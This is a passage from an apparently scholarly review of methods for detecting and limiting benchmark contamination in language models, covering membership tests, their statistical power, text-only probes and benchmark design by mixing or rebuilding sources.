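Dataset inference did best where its main assumption held. On Pythia, with random training and held-out parts of the Pile, it was right in 28 of 32 cases. All four misses were on web text, which Maini and colleagues had detected. Zarzecki and colleagues may have missed it because they combined only four membership scores, while the original method used 52.

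Dataset inference gave wrong results when the researchers used the test portion of a benchmark as the unseen set for its training portion. OLMo 2 had trained on neither portion of MMLU or DROP, yet the method reported exposure to the training portions of both for all three model sizes, probably because the two portions differ in difficulty or in how the builders made them. Always answering "not exposed" would have been right in 15 of the 18 OLMo 2 cases, while dataset inference was right in 12 and CoDeC in 9.

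The method also missed real exposure. It failed to detect the training portion of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in any of the seven medical models. In some tests on a family of Polish models, the researchers had only about 1,150 to 1,600 examples per set, and the method often missed exposure there too.

The post-hoc version failed because benchmarks are small. Trained on only 2,000 texts, the generator produced endings that a classifier could recognise from the text alone, with an AUC between 0.79 and 0.90. This difference hid any trace of training. When the researchers used a generator trained on far more text, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 and the number of correct answers rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. But no benchmark builder has that much text of the right kind, and the test portion of GSM8K was too small to run the method.

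CoDeC couldn't distinguish the training portion of a dataset from the held-out portion. On Pythia, its scores indicated strong contamination for every portion of both kinds. This follows from its design, since a model trained on half of a dataset has also learned the format of the other half. On OLMo 2, scores were generally highest for pre-training sources, lower for post-training datasets and lowest for benchmarks used only for evaluation, but the groups overlapped. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend CoDeC only for comparisons, such as running many models on one benchmark and looking for outliers.

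They compared models from Google, Alibaba and Meta in this way, although the models' training data is not fully public. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that dataset inference did not flag on GSM8K, and its CoDeC scores were consistently lower. They infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on GSM8K's training problems. This inference is shaky because the same method had missed MedQA in all seven medical models, including Google's own MedGemma.

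The researchers used default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. But a builder auditing a model whose training data is undisclosed can't check whether tuning has made the test more accurate.

### How much exposure a test can detect

When a test finds no exposure, either the benchmark is clean or the test was too weak. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) use the test's power, which is the probability that it detects exposure of a given extent, to tell these cases apart.

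Suppose a membership test gives unseen items an average score of μ₀, with standard deviation σ, and seen items an average score of μ₁. The test's efficacy is

e = |μ₁ − μ₀| / σ

Now suppose that a fraction α of a benchmark's m items is exposed. The average score over the benchmark then shifts by α(μ₁ − μ₀). Chance alone makes that average vary with a standard deviation of σ/√m. Measured in those standard deviations, the size of the shift is

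α × e × √m

No test can have an efficacy above the separability ρ. Here ρ² is the average of (r − 1)² over unseen items, where r is how many times more likely a given response from the model is for a seen item than for an unseen one. The product α × ρ × √m therefore limits every test that uses the same kind of access to the model. If this product is close to zero, no such test can detect exposure much more often than it raises false alarms.

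The smallest fraction of leaked items that a test can detect shrinks with the square root of the number of items in the benchmark, so four times as many items only halve it. The same number of leaked items is harder to detect in a larger benchmark.

To turn this into a planning formula, take a test with a false-positive rate of 5%. It reports exposure when the average is more than 1.645 standard deviations above what unseen items would give. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the expected shift has to be about 0.841 higher, or 2.486 in total. The smallest fraction the test can reliably detect is therefore

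α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

With an efficacy of 0.2 and 500 items, this is 2.486/(0.2 × 22.4), or about 56%, so more than half of the benchmark must have leaked before the test has an 80% chance of detecting the leak. To detect exposure of 10% of the items, the builder would need (2.486/(0.1 × 0.2))², or about 15,500 items.

If the scores of seen and unseen items follow bell curves of equal width, an efficacy of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. The best test in Duan and colleagues' study of the largest Pythia model achieved that AUC, so 0.2 is not a pessimistic choice. The AUC of 0.99 that Shi and colleagues found for GSM8K problems in OLMo 2 would correspond to an efficacy of about 3.3. At that efficacy, 500 items would be enough to detect exposure of about 3%.

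Shihab and colleagues give these values of α_min for other cases:

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Not detectable | Not detectable | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 4% |

"Not detectable" means that the test would lack power even if every item had leaked.

These figures assume that the tester already knows how the model scores unseen items. In practice, the tester has to estimate this from a limited set of n₀ unseen items, and m in the formula shrinks to

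m_eff = 1 / (1/m + 1/n₀)

With 500 benchmark items and 250 unseen ones, m_eff is only 167, and the smallest fraction of leaked items that the test can detect at an efficacy of 0.2 rises from 56% to 96%. Adding benchmark items doesn't solve this, because m_eff stays below 250 however large the benchmark is, which keeps the smallest detectable fraction at 79% or more.

The formula also gives too few items when samples are small. Shihab and colleagues tried it on nine combinations of model and text that passed their checks. It gave between 14 and 72 items for 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. In the eight cases where they could estimate the number of items needed, the formula typically gave about 60% of that number. It did better at 208 to 371 items, where it was within a factor of two. The 56% and the 15,500 therefore show the rough scale of the problem but are not reliable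 enough for planning an audit. For planning, the researchers recommend simulating the exact test on items whose status is known. In their trials, the sample sizes chosen this way gave 79% to 92% power in eight cases, and the simulation produced no sample size in the ninth.

Efficacy also depends on the form the leaked items take. The researchers continued training a small Pythia model on SQuAD questions, with four copies of each, and measured how far its scores on those questions diverged from its scores on held-out ones. On roughly the same scale as efficacy, the difference was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled. Training on the answers alone gave a difference of −0.01, which is indistinguishable from no exposure. The amount of leaked text varied between conditions, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

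"No evidence of contamination" is nearly meaningless unless the report also states the test's power. If 50 of 500 items leaked, the earlier test with an efficacy of 0.2 would detect the leak about 12% of the time, and it would flag a clean benchmark 5% of the time. A useful report would state that the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting a leak of 56% or more of the items, and that it detected none. Readers could then see that a leak of a third of the items remains quite possible.

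For a closed model, a builder usually can't make even that statement. To measure efficacy, the builder needs matched items, some that the model is known to have seen and some that it is known not to have seen, and Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders rarely have them. The builder can only assume a range of efficacies and report what the test could have detected at each.

### Audits that need only text

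Two methods from 2026 do without probabilities, so in principle a builder can use them on closed models. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea behind CoDeC. Their method works like this:

1. Give the model the beginning of a document from the dataset and let it produce the next token.
2. Do the same with extracts from three similar documents in front.
3. Note whether the extracts turned a wrong guess into a right one (help) or a right guess into a wrong one (harm).
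4. Repeat this at other positions and in other documents, and compute the share of changes that were harmful.

In a patent text from Pythia's training data, the extracts helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, so 85% of the changes were harmful. In a patent text from 2025, they helped at 10 positions and hurt at 1, so 9% of the changes were harmful.

The extracts change the model's guess at only about one position in ten, and each guess requires a call to the model. Lau and colleagues therefore test 16 positions per document, chosen from the words that also appear in the extracts. Choosing positions this way takes about a third as many calls as choosing them at random. An audit of 100 documents needs at most 3,200 calls.

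On 11 open models with known training data, the method distinguished datasets in the training data from datasets outside it with an AUC of 0.952. Three earlier text-only methods had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.73, and CoDeC, which has access to probabilities, had 0.961. But the unseen datasets were all newer than the models' training data, so part of the difference between the two groups may be due to date, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. They also consider randomly splitting one dataset into training and held-out portions unsuitable for this kind of test, because the portions share so much wording. The method therefore probably has CoDeC's weakness, and a high score may only mean that the model trained on similar text.

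The method did not work well on commercial models. It requires prefill, a feature that lets the user write the beginning of a reply for the model to continue. Some providers have withdrawn the feature from newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had it, but 93% of their replies without extracts addressed the user instead of continuing the document, and the right token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Scores for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate datasets that the models had probably seen from datasets published in 2026. On all five models, MMLU scored no higher than the new datasets. The researchers suggest that strong models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that adding the extracts makes little difference.

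Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, look at answers instead of wording. Their Zero-CoT Probe takes its name from chain of thought (CoT), the working that a model writes out before its answer. A model that has memorised an answer doesn't need the working. The probe has three steps:

1. For each item, have a language model write a twin with a new story and new numbers but the same logic. Two other models must agree that the twin's solution is correct.
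2. Make the model under test answer both versions immediately, without any working.
3. Check whether it does better on the originals than on the twins by more than chance would explain.

One original problem, for example, gives the thickness of a stack of 6 books and the number of pages per inch, and asks for the average number of pages per book, which is 160. Its twin uses 5 notebooks and changes the other numbers, so the answer is 270. A student who had memorised "160" would get only the original right.

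The probe converts the p-value into a "contamination confidence" between 0.5 and 1. For p below about 0.37, it computes

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p), and confidence = B / (B + 1)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not efficacy. A p-value of 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.71, and 0.01 gives 0.89. It would be wrong to read these as the probability that the model is contaminated. They are upper bounds on that probability, for someone who started out thinking contamination as likely as not.

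Alibaba's developers confirmed that they had trained Qwen2.5-Math on problems from MATH. The model answered 49.3% of those problems correctly without showing any working, but only 31.3% of the twins. When the researchers paraphrased the originals and kept the numbers, the model still scored 43.1%. The probe can therefore detect exposure even when the training text and the test differ in wording, which the order test cannot do. On GSM1K, a set of problems published after the model's training, the model scored 23.3% on the originals and 22.2% on the twins, a difference that could be due to chance.

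The twins might be harder to solve in one step, perhaps because their numbers are more awkward. Human reviewers judged 93 of 100 GSM8K pairs and 94 of 100 MATH pairs equally difficult, but they didn't have to solve them without written working. The GSM1K result is better evidence against this possibility, since the same procedure produced those twins and no significant gap appeared.

Lan and colleagues also tested two closed models by instructing them to give only the final answer.

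| Model and benchmark | Originals correct (%) | Twins correct (%) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GSM8K | 55.7 | 53.0 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, MATH-500 | 38.0 | 32.9 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.1, GSM8K | 54.9 | 53.7 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1, MATH-500 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 0.55 |

The researchers make no claim about GPT-5.1's training data. This is prudent because the probe also needs enough items. When they tested it on a model they had contaminated, 50 items gave a confidence of only 0.58, despite a gap of 10 percentage points. With 500 items and a gap of about 8 points, the confidence was 0.999. The gaps for GPT-5.1 are much smaller, so a test of this size could easily miss slight contamination.

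The probe suits a builder with a mathematics benchmark and ordinary access to a closed model. It doesn't yet work for questions without numbers, because the researchers have no procedure for writing twins of those questions.

### What reasoning training hides

Many newer models are trained with reinforcement learning, often by a method called GRPO, to reason at length before answering. During this training the model learns from its own attempts, not from a reference solution, so it may stop assigning an unusually high probability to the wording of a solution it once memorised. According to Shihab and colleagues, *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2026) extends to these models an earlier finding that contamination is easy to hide from detectors.

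Some tests run the same question through a model many times and treat nearly identical answers as a sign of memorisation. Lan and colleagues argue that these tests fail after a model has been trained with GRPO, because that training encourages the model to vary its reasoning.

However, later training doesn't erase every trace. Lau and colleagues compared models before and after post-training on example answers or on people's preferences between answers. The AUC of their method stayed the same or rose slightly for four of the five models and fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for the fifth, OLMo 7B. They did not test reinforcement learning for reasoning in that experiment.

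Lan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math on six paraphrases of each of 2,172 competition problems, with worked solutions, and then ran 800 steps of GRPO. On a sample of 1,000 of the original problems, the model answered 26.7% correctly without writing out any working, compared with 16.7% of the twins. For the other half of the benchmark, which the model had not seen, the confidence was 0.55. The model still linked the original questions to their answers, even though it had trained on paraphrases and then gone through reinforcement learning.

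But the researchers could see the link only because they could stop the model from reasoning. When they let Qwen2.5-Math write out its working on GSM8K problems from its training data, it solved 95.8% of the originals and 96.2% of the twins, and the probe detected no sign of exposure. Lan and colleagues expect that instructions to skip the working may become less effective as commercial models are optimised for step-by-step reasoning. A builder cannot run this comparison on a model that always reasons before it answers.

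## Mixing sources

Tests of a finished model rarely establish whether it was trained on a benchmark. But the builder can limit the effect of contamination in advance by drawing items from more than one source. "Mixing sources" can mean two things.

Pooling means taking different items from different sources, such as 100 history questions from each of six textbooks. Composing means writing each item so that it needs facts from several sources. For example, answering "Who was king of Sweden when the inventor of dynamite was born?" requires Alfred Nobel's year of birth (1833) and a list of Swedish kings. A model that has memorised one of the six textbooks may be able to recall the answers to a sixth of the pooled questions. Memorising a biography of Nobel isn't enough to answer the composed question unless the biography also mentions the king.

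### What pooling does to the total score

Suppose each source has an independent 50% chance of being in a model's training data, and exposure adds 20 points to the model's score on that source's items. A benchmark with one source is then inflated by either 0 or 20 points. In a benchmark with six sources with equal numbers of items, each exposed source adds about 3.3 points to the overall score.

| | One source | Six sources |
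|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 10 points | 10 points |
| Standard deviation | 10 points | 4.1 points |
| Chance that at least one source is exposed | 50% | 98% |
| Chance of the full 20 points | 50% | 1.6% |

Pooling doesn't reduce the expected inflation at all. It makes extreme results rarer, at the price of making some inflation almost certain.

This is still useful for comparing models. If exposure is also independent between two models, a single-source benchmark has a 50% chance of putting one of them 20 points ahead through exposure alone. With six sources, that would require one model to have seen all of them and the other none, which happens about once in 2,000 cases.

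In practice, the sources are not independent, because a large crawl takes in many public websites together. If the correlation between any two sources is r, the standard deviation for k sources is

SD = 10 × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

With six sources and a correlation r of 0.5 between them, the standard deviation is 7.6 points, compared with 4.1 for independent sources, and adding more sources never brings it below 7. If a crawler always takes all of the sources or none, r is 1 and pooling doesn't reduce the standard deviation. Six textbooks from the same website are little better than one, because a crawler is likely to take or miss them together.

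Some builders draw tasks from many sources. DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, spreads 113 tasks over 91 code repositories, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which introduces a similar benchmark. A leak from one repository would usually affect only one or two tasks, although a single crawl could still collect many repositories.

### Choosing sources that developers are less likely to have

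To lower the expected inflation, a builder has to add sources that are less likely to be in the training data. If three of the six sources had a 10% chance of exposure instead of 50%, the expected inflation would fall from 10 points to 6.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, chose their sources with this in mind. Their benchmark has 1,865 programming tasks from 41 repositories, in three sets:

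| Set | Repositories | Tasks | Who can see the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 11, under copyleft licences | 731 | Anyone |
| Held-out | 12, under copyleft licences | 858 | Only the builders |
| Commercial | 18, bought from start-ups | 276 | Only the builders, who publish the scores |

No repository contributes more than 100 tasks, or about 14% of the public set. If exposure to one repository added 20 points on its tasks, the public score would rise by less than 3 points.

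Copyleft licences, such as the GPL, let anyone use the code but require people who distribute work derived from it to do so on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code. *AgentSeal*, an audit posted on Hugging Face's forum in 2026, objects that a licence doesn't stop code from spreading. People copy repositories, include them in other projects and use them in courses, so a model developer could collect the code from somewhere else.

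The audit found text from the reference fixes for 234 of the 731 public tasks (32%) in repositories other than the original. It could not date these copies, and people using the benchmark may have made some of them. Only 12 tasks matched text in the audit's own index of likely training material. The post also reports that 76 source repositories are probably in a large public code corpus, which can't be right as stated, because the public set has only 11 source repositories. The audit gives good reason to doubt that the licence keeps code out of training data, but it doesn't show that any developer trained on these tasks.

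OpenAI offers some evidence that the choice of sources helped. It questioned models about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in the same way. It found some recall of SWE-bench Pro, but the cases were "significantly rarer and less egregious", and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

However, the fixes in SWE-bench Pro are also much longer. They average 107 lines across four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. Longer fixes are harder to recite, so the absence of complete recited fixes is only weak evidence that the choice of sources helped. The rarity of recall in general is better evidence, but OpenAI gives no counts.

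In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, for instance because the hidden tests require something that the task description omits. OpenAI doesn't blame contamination, but it reports that the pass rate of leading models on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The later rate seems higher than a set with that many broken tasks should allow.

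OpenAI's human reviewers judged 34.1% of the tasks to be broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the fault they chose most often was a lax test that accepts incomplete solutions. A model that passed every sound task and every task with a lax test would score about 75%. A model that scored 80.3% must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or misleading descriptions. It may have guessed what the tests required from the surrounding code, or it may have known how the project's programmers made the change, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django task in SWE-bench Verified.

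### Comparing one source with another

Pooling also lets a builder report a separate score for each source. If a model does far better on one source than on the rest, the builder knows where to look for a leak.

Scores on different sources are hard to compare because the sources differ in many ways besides exposure. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro but only 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Training on public code could explain the gap, but Deng and colleagues think the commercial code bases are harder to work with. The scores are compatible with either explanation or both.

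The held-out set would make a fairer comparison, since its tasks resemble the public ones. If a model scored much higher on the public set than on the held-out set, it might have trained on the published tasks. But the held-out tasks also come from open-source repositories. A model that had trained on all 23 repositories could have the same advantage on both sets, which would leave no gap between its scores.

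Benchmark builders can make difficulty a less likely explanation by choosing a task that nobody should be able to do without prior exposure. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) describes a test in which models had to name the file that needed changing, without access to the repository. They were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench and much less often on tasks from other benchmarks. Some projects may have file names that are easier to guess, but ordinary programming skill seems unlikely to explain such a high score.

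Another way is to alter the items and compare how much the scores fall for each source. Each source then serves as its own baseline, so differences in difficulty between sources matter less. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the code bases behind programming tasks without changing what the code does. The disguise lowered four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, but did not lower their scores on tasks from March 2026, which are newer than the models. If the disguise had only made the work harder, it should have lowered scores on both sets of tasks.

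Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to *MultivationBench*, a benchmark with pooled sources. Its 16,092 questions ask why characters in illustrated stories behave as they do. The stories come from three existing datasets. SSID has short stories in the style of social media posts, while StoryReasoning and MovieBench have longer, film-like ones. The researchers took 100 examples from each dataset and compared a model's performance on the original story text and on a paraphrase.

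| Source | Change after paraphrasing | Researchers' rating of the contamination risk |
|---|---|---|
| MovieBench | −0.07 | Low |
| SSID | −0.03 | Low |
| StoryReasoning | +0.06 | Very low |

A model that relied on memorised wording should score lower on a paraphrased item than on the original. Scores fall most on MovieBench. Chung and colleagues find this plausible because text about films is common on the web.

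If these changes are fractions of the maximum score, −0.07 means about seven fewer correct answers in 100, which could easily be chance. The StoryReasoning result suggests how much the figures can vary, because memorising the original wording would not make a model do better on a paraphrase. The samples are too small to rank the three sources by exposure or to rule out a moderate effect in any of them.

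The researchers also don't name the model they used for this comparison, although they evaluated eight models on the benchmark. A low result for one model would not rule out contamination in the other seven. Benchmark builders could still usefully copy the design, using several hundred examples per source and reporting results separately for each model.

### Composing items from several sources

Pooling leaves each item dependent on one source, so a model that has seen that source can still recall the answer. Composing items from several sources makes this less likely. Suppose an item needs one fact from each of two sources, and exposure helps only if the model has seen both. If each source again has an independent 50% chance of exposure, there is a 25% chance that the model has seen both. The expected inflation is then 5 points instead of 10, and with three sources it is 2.5.

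These figures are optimistic. With a correlation of 0.5 between two sources, the chance that the model has seen both rises to 37.5%, and the expected inflation rises to 7.5 points. Knowing only one of the facts can also help, especially in a multiple-choice test, where it may rule out some options.

Angulo and colleagues recommend items that require several sources as a remedy for derivative contamination, in which the training data contains an item's source but not the item itself. How well this works depends on how the item combines the facts.

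For *Encyclo-K*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) extracted 21,525 true statements from 62 university textbooks and had a language model write false versions of them. A program builds each question from 8 to 10 statements. Each answer option is a combination of two to four of them, and the model being tested has to pick the right combination.

No model could memorise every possible question, because there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose nine statements from a stock of just 500. But a model can judge each statement separately, so one that has memorised the textbooks could recognise which statements differ from the original text and work out the right option from there. A leak of the stock itself would be worse, because a model that had learnt which statements are true could answer any question built from them. All 43,019 statements, true and false, come to about 14 million tokens, which is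 very little for training data.

Liang and colleagues report two results in support of their design, but neither tests exposure. DeepSeek-R1 judged 69.28% of single statements correctly but answered only 48.99% of the full questions correctly. The full-question score may be lower simply because a full question offers more chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, a model with 69% accuracy would judge three statements in a row correctly only about a third of the time.

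The model's score also stayed between 46.32% and 48.84% across five newly generated question sets, which the researchers take as evidence that the design resists memorisation. But a model that had memorised every textbook would also have stable scores, because all five sets draw on the same statements. A more direct test would be to train a model on some of the textbooks and compare its scores on questions from those books with its scores on questions from the others.

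Combining facts works better when the model needs one fact to find the next, as in the question about Nobel. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested this under controlled conditions by training four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

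The models knew the individual facts, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They did well when they could write out the steps. If the two facts had appeared in the same training document, the models also did well when answering immediately.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar failure in models that answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. Training on text that combined facts about certain people helped the models answer new questions that combined facts about those people, but not about anyone else.

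Combining facts in one question can therefore stop a model from giving a memorised answer straight away, but only if no training document already combines them. Even then it may not, because Balesni and colleagues found that models could often combine an invented fact with one they had learnt in pre-training. A model that reasons before it answers can also recall the facts one by one and put them together. This is no problem if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can combine what it knows, but exposure to the sources still inflates the score if it is meant to test whether a model can find or derive the facts.

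A builder also can't be sure that the facts are in separate documents. An article about the song *Imagine* may well mention both John Lennon and Yoko Ono, so a model might not need two steps to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that builders can't check for such documents in the training data of most widely used models.

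Benchmark builders can at least remove obvious shortcuts. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026), about a course in which participants write benchmark questions, includes a checklist for this. The writers enter combinations of the question's terms into several search engines to check that no page already gives the answer by the same reasoning. They replace any clue that identifies the answer by itself, such as a book's ISBN. They also check whether the first and last clues lead to the answer without the steps in between. A builder who finds a page that gives the answer by the same reasoning should rewrite the question, but finding no such page doesn't rule out a shortcut.

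## Reconstructing assets instead of copying them

A question can combine facts from several sources and still include a chart copied from one of them. A model that has memorised the source paper may be able to answer without reading the chart. To prevent this, a builder can reconstruct the asset, which means making a new chart, table, code base, dataset or website to the same specification. Nobody has published the pixels or text of the new version, so no model can have memorised them. But a model may still have memorised the content, and how much that helps it depends on how much of the original the builder keeps.

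### Four ways to use a published chart

Suppose a chemistry paper has a bar chart showing yields of 62% for catalyst A, 71% for B, 88% for C and 54% for D. A benchmark question asks by how many percentage points the best catalyst beats the runner-up. The answer is 17, which also appears in the paper's abstract.

| What the builder does | Correct answer | What a model that remembers the paper can still use |
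|---|---|---|
| Copies the chart | 17 | The image, the numbers and the answer |
| Redraws it from the same numbers | 17 | The numbers and the answer |
| Redraws it with 79% for B and 84% for C | 5 | Which catalysts did well |
| Draws a new chart from invented data | A new number | Nothing specific to the paper |

Redrawing a chart from the same numbers stops the model from recognising the image. But the labels and the question may be enough for the model to recall the paper, and because the numbers are the same, it can still answer correctly without using the chart.

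Changing the numbers makes the remembered answer wrong, so a model that answers "17" when the chart shows 84% and 79% is probably remembering the paper. However, changing the numbers only helps if it changes the answer to the question. C is still the best catalyst in the altered chart, so a question about which catalyst is best would have the same answer as before.

Invented data removes everything specific to the paper, but a model can sometimes guess what an invented chart shows. Without seeing the chart, it could guess that a shop sells more umbrellas in wet months. Practice on similar items can also help a model, as it did with Spiesberger and colleagues' murder mysteries.

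Builders have the same choices for other assets. Chen and colleagues disguised code bases without changing what the code did, which is like redrawing a chart from the same numbers. The disguise removed familiar names and wording, but a model that remembered the cause of a bug could still use that knowledge. A builder who wants to test whether a model can operate an online shop could copy an existing shop's pages, keep its menus but change the products and prices, or design a new shop.

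### When the training data contains the source

Redrawing every figure and keeping the whole benchmark private doesn't prevent derivative contamination, because the source of an item may still be in the training data. In the clinical-genomics example from Angulo and colleagues, suppose one question describes a patient's symptoms and asks which gene is responsible. A model trained on the published case report behind the question may connect the symptoms with the gene without using any of the evidence. Redrawing the patient's family tree or rewording the symptoms doesn't remove that connection.

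Angulo and colleagues distinguish this from a direct leak by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. Privacy would have kept a paraphrase of the question out of the training data, but it would not have prevented the exposure in the genomics example, because the case reports were public before the benchmark existed. The researchers consider the problem widespread in medicine, law and cybersecurity, where experts usually have to document an answer publicly before anyone can use it in a test.

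In these fields, the builder often can't change the answer either. An altered catalyst chart still tests chart reading, but swapping the responsible gene for another makes the question medically false. The builder can instead write questions from sources that were never public, such as unpublished patient records, but those records raise privacy problems. Another option is to require information from several sources, which has the limits described earlier.

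If neither is possible, the builder can at least disclose the problem. Angulo and colleagues provide a sample record for a clinical-genomics benchmark. It lists derivative contamination as not controlled, but direct contamination as controlled because the builders did not publish the scored items with their answers. Such disclosure is rare. In their audit of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, 11% touched on whether the source material was public, and none dealt with it fully.

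### What a rebuilt task still shares with its source

*DATALOGBENCH* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) rebuilt programming tasks whose sources were all public. Datalog is a language that uses logical rules to derive new facts from given ones. For example, two rules can derive every pair of towns connected by a route from a list of roads between towns. One rule covers towns joined by a direct road, and the other extends any known route by one more road. In each of the benchmark's 136 tasks, the model receives a question in English and a description of the data, and has to write the program.

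The researchers took the tasks from four public collections, renamed the tables, standardised the data types and generated new input data. If a model reproduced one of the published programs word for word, the program would fail because it refers to tables that don't exist in the task.

This prevents a model from succeeding by reciting the text, but the model can still reuse the method. For example, the two rules for finding routes have the same structure whatever the tables are called. Li and colleagues regard reusing the method as ordinary competence for standard problems that any Datalog programmer knows. For more unusual programs, such as a particular design for analysing how software uses memory, remembering the method is closer to real exposure, and they acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

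The researchers do have a partial control, because the published program for 27 of the tasks was in another language, Gödel, and they wrote the Datalog versions and input data themselves. If models relied on remembered Datalog text, they should do worse on these tasks than on the other 109. Averaged over six models and four prompt formats, the models did slightly better on the 27 tasks, with 59.1% correct compared with 56.5%.

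However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −10.9 to 15.4 points, so the published programs could have given models an advantage of almost 11 points. The two groups also differ in subject matter, and the logic behind the 27 tasks was also public, but in another language. Li and colleagues call the result weak evidence either way.

They also searched 10,608 programs written by the models for names that occur in the original sources but not in the task. The search found 1,831, but most look like coincidences. In 638 cases, the researchers had independently chosen the same name for their own solution to the same task. Many others were obvious choices, such as "Reach" in a program about reachability. This check would not detect a model that copied the structure of a published program but used the task's own names.

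The researchers decided not to sort the tasks into "exposed" and "clean". To do so, they would have had to match names against the original sources, and finding no matches for a task might only mean that they had renamed it more thoroughly than others.

In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead kept the original data and wrote new questions about it. Their benchmark, LongDS, uses datasets from Kaggle, a website where people share data and publish their analyses as notebooks, which combine code with its results. The researchers used the notebooks only as a guide to how an analyst might proceed. The 68 tasks average about 33 questions each, and later questions in a task build on earlier ones.

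In a task about Netflix's catalogue, for instance, one question temporarily changes the cut-off for a long film. A later question goes back to the scores from before the analysis introduced a penalty. The source notebooks don't follow these steps, so a model can't answer by repeating the notebooks' conclusions. Most answers also consist of several numbers, such as a ranked list with scores.

Xu and colleagues checked for copying by measuring how much of each task's text, including the solution code and answers, also occurs in its source notebook. The average overlap was 2.32% for runs of 4 words and 0.94% for runs of 13 words. The standard deviation for 13-word runs was 2.73 points, almost three times the average, so a few tasks must overlap much more than the rest. Some of the overlap may be standard lines of code that appear in many notebooks.

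This check covers only the notebook on which each task was based. The builders collected four notebooks for every dataset or competition they considered, and a model may have learnt about the data from any of them. The overlap figures also don't show whether the model has seen the dataset itself, which is public and unchanged.

### Asking the question without the asset

A more direct check is to ask the model the benchmark's questions without the chart, dataset or code base needed to answer them. If it still answers many correctly, it must be getting the answers from somewhere else. This withheld-asset test needs only text output, so it works on closed models.

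Xu and colleagues tried it on two models:

| Model | Score with the data (%) | Score without the data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.50 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.97 | 1.24 |

Guessing contributes very little here, since hardly anyone could guess several exact numbers. Even the few correct answers may not be due to recall. Some questions may be answerable by common sense, and the language model that marked the answers sometimes accepted wrong ones. People who reviewed 450 of its decisions from the main evaluation found 22 such errors.

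For multiple-choice questions, the result takes more work to interpret. Suppose a model answers 45% of a set of chart questions correctly without seeing the charts, and each question has four options. Random guessing would give 25%. If the model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate g, its score without the charts is

s = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

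With s = 0.45 and g = 0.25, k is about 27%. But this share includes questions the model answered by common sense, such as those about umbrella sales, and questions where the wording of the options revealed the answer.

To separate these from recall, the builder can run the same test on similar questions about charts made from invented data, which the model can't have seen. If the model answers 40% of those correctly without the charts, 40% is a better estimate of g, and k falls to about 8%. This assumes that the answers to both sets of questions are equally easy to guess.

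*The SWE-Bench Illusion* also used a withheld-asset test, in which models had to name the file that needed changing without seeing the code. Its comparison with tasks from other benchmarks served the same purpose as the invented charts.

A low score is harder to interpret. The model may have refused to guess, so the builder should tell it to answer even if it is unsure. A model can also benefit from exposure without knowing any answers in advance. If it has read several notebooks about a Kaggle dataset, it may know which columns contain errors and how other analysts cleaned them. That knowledge doesn't help it answer questions without the data, but it saves work once the data is available. The same applies to Grok 4.5 and Cursor's code base.

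The LongDS scores therefore show that models can't answer its questions from memory, but not that the models had never seen the notebooks or the data. Even a model that had memorised every source notebook would probably score close to zero without access to the data, because the questions are new.

### Writing new items to an old specification

A builder can also replace the whole item. In an early and influential attempt, GSM1K (2024), researchers wrote new grade-school mathematics problems that matched GSM8K in difficulty. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, some model families scored lower on the new problems than on the old ones, which suggested that they had overfitted to GSM8K. MMLU-CF (2025) did the same for MMLU with newly collected and rewritten questions, and its builders concluded that the original had leaked.

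Such a twin may not be new to models trained after its publication. Lan and colleagues could use GSM1K as unseen problems because the model they tested was older than the dataset.

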